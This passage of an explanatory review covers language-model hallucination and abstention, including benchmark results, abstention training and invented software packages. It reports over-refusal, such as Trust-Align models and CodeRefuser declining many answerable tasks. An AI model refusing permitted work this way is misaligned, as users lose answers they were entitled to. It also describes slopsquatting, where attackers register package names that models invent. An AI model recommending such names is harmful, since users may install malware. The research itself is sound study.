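Some abstention training teaches models to avoid errors by refusing too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned with Trust-Align. The training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions. The 7-billion-parameter model attempted 42.7% after the same training, while every configuration without Trust-Align attempted at least 78.7%.

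Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered about 170 (43.2%) of the 395 questions that its fine-tuned version wrongly declined. Part of this loss occurs because Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the supplied documents do not state the answer, whereas *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory. Overall, fine-tuning moved the models along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining but did not improve that trade-off.

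This objection is weaker against the methods of Arora and colleagues and of Terven and colleagues. The most cautious AIME model kept most of its right answers, and the checker answered more questions than the original model did when it relied on its recalibrated confidence. Developers should compare the number of correct answers a method loses with the number of errors it avoids, since the abstention rate doesn't measure either.

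### Recognising ignorance or recognising hard questions

A model may learn to abstain on questions that look hard, whether or not it knows the answer. A question about an obscure footballer resembles many questions labelled "I don't know", so the model might refuse to answer even if it has learned the answer. It might also confidently answer a question about a famous person when it hasn't learned the minor detail being asked about.

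Consistent with this, An and colleagues report that their models abstained more on questions about invented entities than on questions with false premises about familiar things. After training on the cleaned labels, for example, Qwen3-8B abstained on 94.5% of the questions about invented entities and 67.6% of those with false premises. They suggest that familiar names encourage overconfidence. High abstention scores on uniformly hard tests prove little, because a model that refused every question would also score well.

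There is also evidence that training can act on more than a question's surface features. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), Qwen3-4B's reasoning often identified that a problem lacked a necessary premise, but in more than 40% of these cases the model made up an answer anyway. Training on a single unlabelled example reduced this rate nearly tenfold. Probes of the original model found its detection of missing premises unchanged, and one example is unlikely to teach a model what hard questions look like. The training therefore seems to have linked the model's existing ability to detect missing premises to its decision to abstain. However, this evidence concerns gaps visible in the problem itself, whereas a question about someone's birthday looks complete even when the training data lacks the answer.

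For facts from training, the Llama models' hidden states predicted whether answers were correct much better than the wording of the questions did. Kazei attributed this to abstention training. A more direct test would use pairs of questions similar in style and difficulty, where the model can answer only one question in each pair.

### New subjects and ageing labels

Abstention often transfers poorly to new kinds of question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning does not carry over well to other subjects, and that later fine-tuning can erode it. When Terven and colleagues applied their checker to NQ-Open without retraining it, it performed better than the original model's confidence, but 43% of the answers it released were wrong. Its average score was −0.012, below the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on every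 question.

The checker could still tell right answers from wrong ones on the new questions, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.852 on TriviaQA, but the threshold for releasing an answer transferred less well. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model, where a trained classifier's abstention score transferred but its decisions were slightly worse than those from the untrained model's own prompt. Refitting the threshold on a few hundred labelled questions from the new subject may therefore recover much of the loss. Automatic grading also exaggerates the problem, because it marks some correct answers as wrong. Terven and colleagues found 40 such errors when they reviewed 150 responses, and correcting them raised the checker's NQ-Open score to −0.004.

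Arora and colleagues had better results. They trained only on mathematics, then tested on AbstentionBench, which includes questions on history, medicine and geography. The most cautious instruction gave an average abstention score (F1, which combines precision and recall) of 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard assistant version of a similar model. Many of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable for anyone, so the result is weaker evidence of whether the model recognises facts it failed to learn.

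The labels can also go out of date. R-Tuning records what a model could answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning may remove some of that knowledge, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Later training may add facts that the model has learned to say it doesn't know. A model trained to name a company's chief executive will still confidently name her after she leaves. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because it scores the model's current answers throughout training, but it cannot account for later events. Developers would need to rebuild the labels after each major update, which is easier for a separate checker than for the model itself.

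False facts are a further problem for labels that come from a probe. R-Tuning would teach a model to say "I don't know" about Boris's birthday if the answer key has the right date. A probe that detects recall would probably count the false date as known, and An and colleagues' method would then keep the correct date as the training target, which amounts to fine-tuning on a new fact.

Some methods don't use labels. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) have a model reconstruct the question from its own reasoning and abstain if the result differs too much from what the user asked. Across nine datasets, gpt-oss-120b correctly decided whether to answer or abstain 76% of the time with this method, compared with 65% with the best alternative. This approach should work best when a model has filled in a detail missing from the question. It would probably miss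 an invented birthday, because the model has understood the question.

### Answering with a hedge

When a model abstains, the reader loses any partial information it could have given. An answer with a 30% chance of being right is a poor basis for a decision but may be a useful lead for a search. A hedged answer such as "Probably 1882, but check this" also lets readers decide whether to rely on it. They may need 50% confidence for a quiz and 99% for a medical dose, but a model that abstains must apply one threshold to both.

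A model can also give a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is more likely to be true and still useful. They warn that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) has models attach a confidence figure to every sentence, so a reader could trust most of a paragraph and check only a date marked with low confidence.

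Hedges help only if they appear on the wrong responses. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges on people working with an AI system. When the researchers hedged every incorrect response and no correct ones, people accepted 34% of the incorrect responses instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct responses hardly changed. When the system's own uncertainty determined the placement, acceptance fell by 16 points for the errors it flagged and by 18 points for correct responses, and neither change was statistically significant. The test was small, with only 36 incorrect responses in the first comparison, but it suggests that badly placed hedges may reduce trust in correct responses as much as in incorrect ones.

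Hedging is better than abstaining when the model has a plausible answer, its confidence is a reasonably good guide to whether that answer is correct, and the reader can check it. Abstaining is safer when people or software will act on the answer directly. When the prompt omits something only the user knows, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medication, the model should ask for it, since a hedged dose would still be a guess.

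## How often current models admit that they do not know

In early December 2026, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, a large test of factual recall, answered 79% of the questions correctly. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it admitted that it did not know. Another model answered fewer questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to only about 4% of the questions it did not get right. Both results come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page run by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. Models do worse on unanswerable questions and in long answers with citations, although the published results for those cover older models.

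### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in law, health, business, software and two other domains. It then rewrote or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. For example, it narrowed a question about which case "addressed remoteness of damage in contract law" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

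Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt includes instructions to keep the answer short and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance but suggests two possible names counts as not attempted, so a model can hedge without a penalty.

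If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that no longer separated the models, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

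Jackson and colleagues kept only questions that leading models found hard, so people asking everyday questions should see fewer errors than these figures suggest. They also warn that the questions may favour models related to GPT-5, which helped write them. The grading is also strict, so some of the "hallucinations" are incomplete answers rather than inventions. In one example from the grader's instructions, "1.5" is marked incorrect because the right version of a software package is "1.5.0".

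### Why accuracy and hallucination rate rank models differently

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led version 1.1 in early December with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

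Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%. Its accuracy was at most about 66%, because anything higher would have put its net score in the top three. The table shows what these figures mean for 1,000 questions, using 66% for Carbon and, for illustration, a much lower 40%:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
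|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 66% accurate | 660 | 14 | 326 | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 40% accurate | 400 | 24 | 576 | 6% |

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Carbon's accuracy is 66%, it is the better choice once a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If its accuracy is 40%, the harm would have to be about 4 times the good. Accuracy matters more to someone who wants as many answers as possible and will check the important ones. A low hallucination rate matters more in software that searches a database whenever the model abstains, because an abstention then only means running a search. Jackson and colleagues likewise suggest that models with less knowledge but few hallucinations may suit systems with search tools.

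A model with a low hallucination rate can still get most of its answers wrong. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. Leaving out partly right answers, these figures imply that 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5. Haiku declined far more questions, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

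Very small models can therefore rank well on hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis listed a model with about 1 billion parameters as having the lowest rate, 1%, on the first version of the test in August 2026. In December, a 1.7-billion-parameter model came third on version 1.1, with 8%. A model with an 8% rate still gives more wrong answers than right ones if it gets fewer than 7% of the questions right.

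The net score also has a weakness, because a model that declines every question gets 0. That would have placed it fourth of 36 models in November 2025, when only three scored above zero. This is a smaller problem now that the best model scores 67.

### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson and colleagues found that, among the tested models with published parameter counts, larger models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a better net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family because it guessed less often.

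Successive versions of one model can show the same pattern. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% on the first version of the test, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score did not change.

Some of these results include answers from more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the questions in place of Fable 5, which is called a fallback. Fable 5.2's December results also have a fallback label.

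Part of the conflict between accuracy and hallucination rate is arithmetic. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 50 of the 90 questions that it left unanswered or got partly right in the table, it would have 840 right answers and the same 120 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would still rise from 57% to 75%, because those 120 errors would be a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. With those weights, learning the 50 answers would lower the model's index by about 0.4 points.

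There may also be a real effect, because a model that knows more has partial knowledge of more things. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates to ask models about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled more with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, which encourages a guess, while an invented one leaves none. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal. The test had only 50 questions of each kind.

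Developers seem able to change how often a model guesses. A second Gemini 4 model, Argon, also had a hallucination rate of about 4%, which would be a surprising coincidence if nobody had trained for it. The Intelligence Index gives developers a reason to train for a low rate. When version 1.1 launched, 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so memorised questions were not inflating the scores. But this comparison cannot detect abstention tuned to the test's prompt and format, because that would raise scores equally on both sets. Abstention training often transfers poorly to new kinds of question, so the 4% rate may not hold outside this test.

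The hallucination rate also counts learned falsehoods the same as guesses, although a greater willingness to admit doubt would prevent only the guesses.

### Unanswerable and underspecified questions

Every AA-Omniscience question is meant to have one correct answer and to include the details needed to find it. AbstentionBench tests how models respond to questions that don't meet these conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds. The answer may be unknown to anyone, be a matter of opinion, or have possibly changed since the model's training. The question may also have a false premise, come with context that lacks a necessary detail, or leave the user's intention unclear.

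One study tested 20 models and measured how often each declined to answer when it should have. Depending on the dataset, the models' behavior ranged from nearly always declining, on a set of questions that nobody can answer, to almost never declining, on the medical dataset MediQ. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average rate.

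Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had built them. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions that the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. The reasoning models often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning contained expressions of uncertainty. Allowing more reasoning generally reduced abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

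The evidence on reasoning is narrow because it comes mainly from two pairs of models that are now old. The automatic grader agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies from two models without reasoning training. It may be less accurate on reasoning models, whose replies can express doubt and still end with a firm answer.

Fan and colleagues tested the finding again on newer models and found that reasoning does not always reduce abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure facts, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with it. The questions were about obscure or invented facts and did not leave out details that the user could have supplied, so the original finding may still hold for questions that do. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions to the model) increased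 abstention but did not solve the problem.

### Long answers with citations

Most of HalluHard consists of three-turn conversations. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question. The prompts require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

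An automated judge then extracts individual claims and searches the web for the cited sources, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the judge checks the whole response and counts it as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, import or function. The February 2026 results for two models that were then among the best were:

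| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5, but in one subject both models had a slightly higher rate with search. On research papers, search mostly fixed the references. With search, only 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims and 6.4% of GPT-5.2's had a faulty reference, but the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results.

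These figures measure unsupported claims, which are not always false. A correct statement that cites the wrong paper counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to cite from memory, so the 60% average for Opus 4.5 does not mean that 60% of its statements were untrue. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims about research papers, it agreed 87.9% of the time with two human annotators' joint verdict on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

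In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination became more common in later turns. Between 3 and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, apparently because the model relied on its own earlier text. In programming, the hallucination rate fell, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Fan and colleagues also found that models abstained much more often on their short factual questions than in these long answers. A model that says "I don't know" to a one-line question may still fill a gap in a long reply with an invented detail. AA-Omniscience uses only short questions and explicitly invites models to abstain, which few users do, so its results may overstate how often models admit ignorance in ordinary use.

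### Test questions and everyday questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is closer to ordinary use. Staff at the British fact-checking charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive subjects.

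The errors were mostly of a kind that AA-Omniscience does not test. Some chatbots gave outdated information as current, such as a policy or figure that had since changed. Several gave a rule that applied in one part of the UK as if it applied throughout the UK. The study asked only 22 questions, too few to estimate how common such errors are, but the regional error is easy to make when a question does not say where the user lives. AA-Omniscience's question writer would rewrite or remove such a question as ambiguous. A model can therefore have a very low hallucination rate on that test and still confidently give a reader in Scotland a rule that applies only in England.

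## Code generation: invented packages, wrong interfaces and outdated knowledge

Most programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. Programmers download them as packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. To use a library, a program has to follow its interface, or API, which consists of the exact names of its functions and the parameters they accept. Many of these names are arbitrary. A function that deletes files could be called `delete_blobs` or `remove_blobs`, so a language model has to learn the name from examples, as it would a person's birthday.

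All three kinds of data insufficiency occur in code. A model may have seen a rare function too few times to learn its name. It may have learned a name that was correct until the library's maintainers changed it. The prompt may omit which version of a library the user has installed, although the correct call depends on it.

### A plausible call to a missing function

Suppose a programmer stores log files in Microsoft's Azure cloud and asks a model for code that deletes two of them. The Azure library has a function for this, `delete_blobs` ("blob" is its word for a stored file). A model that has seen few examples might write:

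```python
client.remove_blobs("january.log", "february.log")
```

The line is valid Python and its purpose is clear, but the library has no function with that name. Python looks up the name only when it reaches the line, so the program runs normally until that point, then stops with an error. If the line belongs to a clean-up routine that runs once a month, the error may take weeks to appear. An invented parameter can be harder to notice, because some Python functions accept any extra named parameters and ignore the ones they don't use.

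### Rare interfaces

`delete_blobs` is the answer to one of the 622 tasks in CloudAPIBench, a test of calls to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They then gave models a few lines of code and a comment describing the next step, and checked whether the function's real definition would accept the call the model wrote. The table shows the share of valid calls:

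| Model | Over 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |

The largest and smallest of these models differ by only 9 points on common functions but by 41 on moderately rare ones. A general programming test would not have revealed the weakness, since GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short exercises. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have probably learned many more functions, but some functions will always be rare in public code.

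Documentation helps a great deal if the search finds the right page. Putting the correct function's name and parameters in the prompt raised StarCoder2-3B's valid calls from 42% to 87% overall. But when the search found the right page only half the time, the model's valid calls to common functions fell from 84% to 67%, apparently because irrelevant pages interfered with its recall of names it had already learned. Jain and colleagues therefore tried searching only when a model's first attempt named a function missing from an index of real ones, or when the model's confidence was low. This improved GPT-4o's overall result by 8.2 points. The index check is especially useful because it works even when the model's confidence is high.

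There is much less evidence about little-used programming languages. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that the main early studies of invented packages covered Python and JavaScript, and extends the work to Rust. Models probably make more errors in languages with little public code, for the same reason they do with rare functions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an experiment in which retrieved documentation improved success with unfamiliar Rust functions by up to 13.5%.

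### Interfaces that change

Frequent use does not protect a model from changes to a library. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, asked GPT-5.2 for a program that answers questions about a PDF file using LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Three of the import statements, which tell Python where to find each component, no longer worked. One was:

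```python
from langchain.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader
```

`PyPDFLoader` exists, but the maintainers had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. The model had learned an import path that used to be correct, just as a model may name a company's former chief executive.

Majdoub and colleagues also examined 100 Python files written by models including Mistral and DeepSeek. They found 228 import errors in 84 of the files. In 93 cases the component existed but the import path was wrong, and in 79 the model had left out an import it needed. Only 28 errors (12%) were imports of something that did not exist, such as `OpenAIGym`. The remaining errors were 17 outdated imports and 11 unused ones, which are mostly harmless. The researchers deliberately chose fast-changing libraries, so the 84% figure does not describe Python code in general.

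*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured how changes to three established libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, affect model performance. It tracked every public function through 29 versions and compared models' scores on functions that stayed the same with their scores on functions that maintainers had added, removed or altered. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changing functions. The gap was widest for the most recent versions, and closeness to a model's training cutoff did not explain it. A plausible reason is that public code for older versions has had more time to accumulate. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family scored higher throughout but declined just as steeply.

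Stating the library version in the prompt made no measurable difference. A model that has learned several forms of a function without learning which library version each belongs to can't use the version number. This gap is therefore harder to fix than the missing weight in the question about the dog, where one number would have been enough. Adding a description of what the call should do raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The description left out the function's name, so much of this gain probably came from making the task clearer, and full documentation might help more.

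Most wrong answers were real functions from the right library. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an outdated or unsuitable call often still runs, so an agent gets no error message that would prompt it to check the documentation. They tested the models without tools or step-by-step reasoning, and agents that read the documentation before writing code should do better.

Earlier tests found larger problems. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of the version-specific problems in a benchmark called GitChameleon, with ten attempts at each. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that leading models succeeded 48 to 51% of the time on the benchmark's successor. The same paper cites a study of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions, which maintainers advise against using, in 25 to 38% of cases. It also warns that a model may not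 follow supplied documentation that conflicts with what it learned in training.

### Invented packages

A model can also invent a whole package. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this and tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers took programming questions from Stack Overflow and had a model write more from the descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Few samples included installation commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then compared the names with the package registries' lists from January 2024.

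Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

To test whether models invent package names at random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Many invented names are therefore repeated so consistently that repeated sampling would not expose them. However, when asked whether names from their own output were valid Python packages, three of the four models tested were right more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama, the fourth, called most names valid.

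Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models. Churilov checked the names against the live registries in November. The table gives the share of package mentions that named no real package when the model wrote them:

| Model | Both languages | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
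| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now does as well as its commercial rivals, but the lowest rate of invented packages is no lower than GPT-4 Turbo's was in 2024. The comparison is approximate because Churilov took package names directly from the code and installation commands, without asking the models to list them. The questions have been public since January 2025, so developers may have trained their models on them. None of the models could look anything up.

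Small models still invent far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages the models named did not exist. Retrieval reduced that share to 11.5%.

All these rates depend on what researchers count as an invented package. The 24.7% in the study of defences would have been 32.3% if the researchers had included modules that come with Python. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates of 4.6 to 6.1%, partly because they treated correct import statements as invented packages. A package's name on the registry can differ from the name a program uses to import it, so checking one against the other produces false alarms. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes packages first registered after the model's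 training cutoff, on the grounds that the model could not have learned about them.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, and more than half of these differed from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same web pages, some of which refer to packages by informal names. He also suggests that the models extend naming conventions too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, but distributes them only inside its main package. A model that follows the pattern tells the user to install a module that isn't available separately.

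### Why a repeated invention is a security risk

Trying to install an invented package normally causes a harmless error. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm for free and without review. If an attacker publishes malicious code under a name that models often invent, the next person who follows a model's advice will install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attack depends on models repeating the same invented names, because an attacker gains little from a name that a model produces only once.

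Two harmless experiments show that people or programs try to install packages that models invent. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how Bar Lanyado found that models repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package named `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado published a package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

In January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the package name `react-codeshift`, which seems to combine the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traces the name to a batch of 47 model-written instruction files for AI agents. People copied these files, which spread the name to 237 code repositories. The empty package had an initial burst of about 74 downloads, which is typical of automated scanners, and then one to four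 a day. Eriksen attributes the daily downloads to agents following the instructions, although download counts alone can't establish who was responsible.

Attacks seem rare so far. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, someone registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Part of Churilov's list was accidentally public during those six months. The published names were no more likely to be registered than the others, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of publication.

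### Comparing what generated programs do

Many programming errors vary between attempts, so comparing repeated answers can reveal them, although it misses a name that the model invents every time. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning, but programs can be compared more directly by running them and checking whether their results match. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) have a model write ten programs for a task, run them all on the same ten inputs, and group the programs that give identical results on every input.

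They then measure how far apart the groups are. The distance d between two groups is the average disagreement over the inputs. Two different outputs count as 1, a crash against a normal output also counts as 1, and two different crashes count as 0.8. If pᵢ is the share of programs in group i, and group 1 contains the program that the user will see, the uncertainty score is:

score = Σ pᵢ × d₁ᵢ, over all groups other than group 1

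Suppose six programs agree with the one shown to the user, three differ from it on one input in ten, and one crashes every time. The score is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13. If the three programs instead differed from the shown program on every input, the score would be 0.40. Semantic entropy would be 0.90 in both cases, because the groups are still 6, 3 and 1 and it doesn't measure how much they differ.

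He and colleagues tested the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. The AUROC for identifying wrong programs was:

| Model | Distance score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.844 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.844 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.808 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.825 | 0.687 |

Part of the improvement probably comes from running the programs instead of having a language model judge whether they are equivalent, as the semantic-entropy method did. The distance score also takes little computation, since three programs and three inputs were enough for an AUROC of 0.783 with GPT-4o mini. The method was much weaker on BigCodeBench, where tasks involve many libraries and can have several valid outputs. Its AUROC there was 0.668, even after the researchers changed the method to group programs by whether they met the stated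 requirements.

The score doesn't detect a mistake that all the programs share. If a model is asked for a function that identifies leap years, all ten programs might check only whether the year is divisible by four. They would then agree on every input, including 1900, which was not a leap year, and the score would be 0. Different programs can also look the same if the inputs are poorly chosen. The divisible-by-four rule is always right between 1950 and 2050, so inputs from that period would not separate the faulty programs from correct ones. He et al. acknowledge that wrong programs may agree on every input tested.

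An outdated import can also produce a score of 0. If all ten programs import `PyPDFLoader` from its old location, they all stop with the same error, so they form a single group. Software should therefore treat a crash as a failure regardless of the score.

### Setting a threshold for abstaining

An uncertainty score does not tell a model when to decline a task. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, define the tasks that a model should decline as those where the chance that three attempts all fail is above a chosen limit. If c of n sample programs are correct, the chance that three picked at random are all wrong is:

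H = C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Here C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three programs from n. If four of a task's ten programs are correct, H is 20/120, or 17%. If three are correct, it is 35/120, or 29%. With a limit of 20% on H, the model should attempt the first task and decline the second.

For a new task, nobody knows how many of the model's programs are correct, so the CodeRefuser system estimates this from how much their outputs agree. The model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases. The system discards tests that make many programs crash or give widely differing results, since these inputs are probably invalid. For example, given a negative input, three correct programs for Fibonacci numbers may do three different things: raise an error, return zero or loop forever. The system then groups the programs by their outputs and abstains if no group is large enough. It sets the thresholds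 in advance using tasks with reliable tests.

The table shows what share of the declined tasks the model really should have declined:

| Model | HumanEval, using perplexity | HumanEval, CodeRefuser | MBPP, CodeRefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 36% | 72% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22% | 73% | 49% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41% | 61% | 69% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 72% | 92% | 79% |

CodeLlama's figures are high partly because it fails most of these tasks, so most refusals would be correct anyway. On MBPP, another set of short exercises, about half of Qwen's refusals were unnecessary. The method also misses many tasks, since Zhou and colleagues' combined score for Qwen on HumanEval implies that Qwen declined only about 43% of those it should have.

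CodeRefuser statistically guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the average risk stays below the 20% limit. Declined tasks count as zero risk in this average, so if the system declines 30% of tasks, the average risk on the rest could be as high as 0.20/0.70, or 29%. The guarantee also depends on new tasks resembling the ones used to set the thresholds. All four models are old, and current ones would solve nearly all of these short exercises.

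Reading a model's hidden states takes less compute than generating many programs. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on four open models, including Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe of a single token's hidden state reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, and more elaborate designs did no better. The probes generally performed worse on other kinds of task, much as probes for factual questions did. Klassert also used probes to locate faults. In programs already known to be wrong, the three most suspicious lines included the fault 81% of the time in the best setting. Finding faulty lines was much harder when the set also contained correct programs.

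Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, evaluated 16 uncertainty measures on code generation and two kinds of error detection, and found that none was reliable across all the tasks. Standard calibration did not consistently fix this. They propose that when a model abstains, the system should get help. If the model lacks knowledge of a library, the system would supply the documentation or run a compiler. If the request is unclear, it would add detail, and if the task is too hard, it would break the task into smaller parts.

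### Checks that do not depend on the model's confidence

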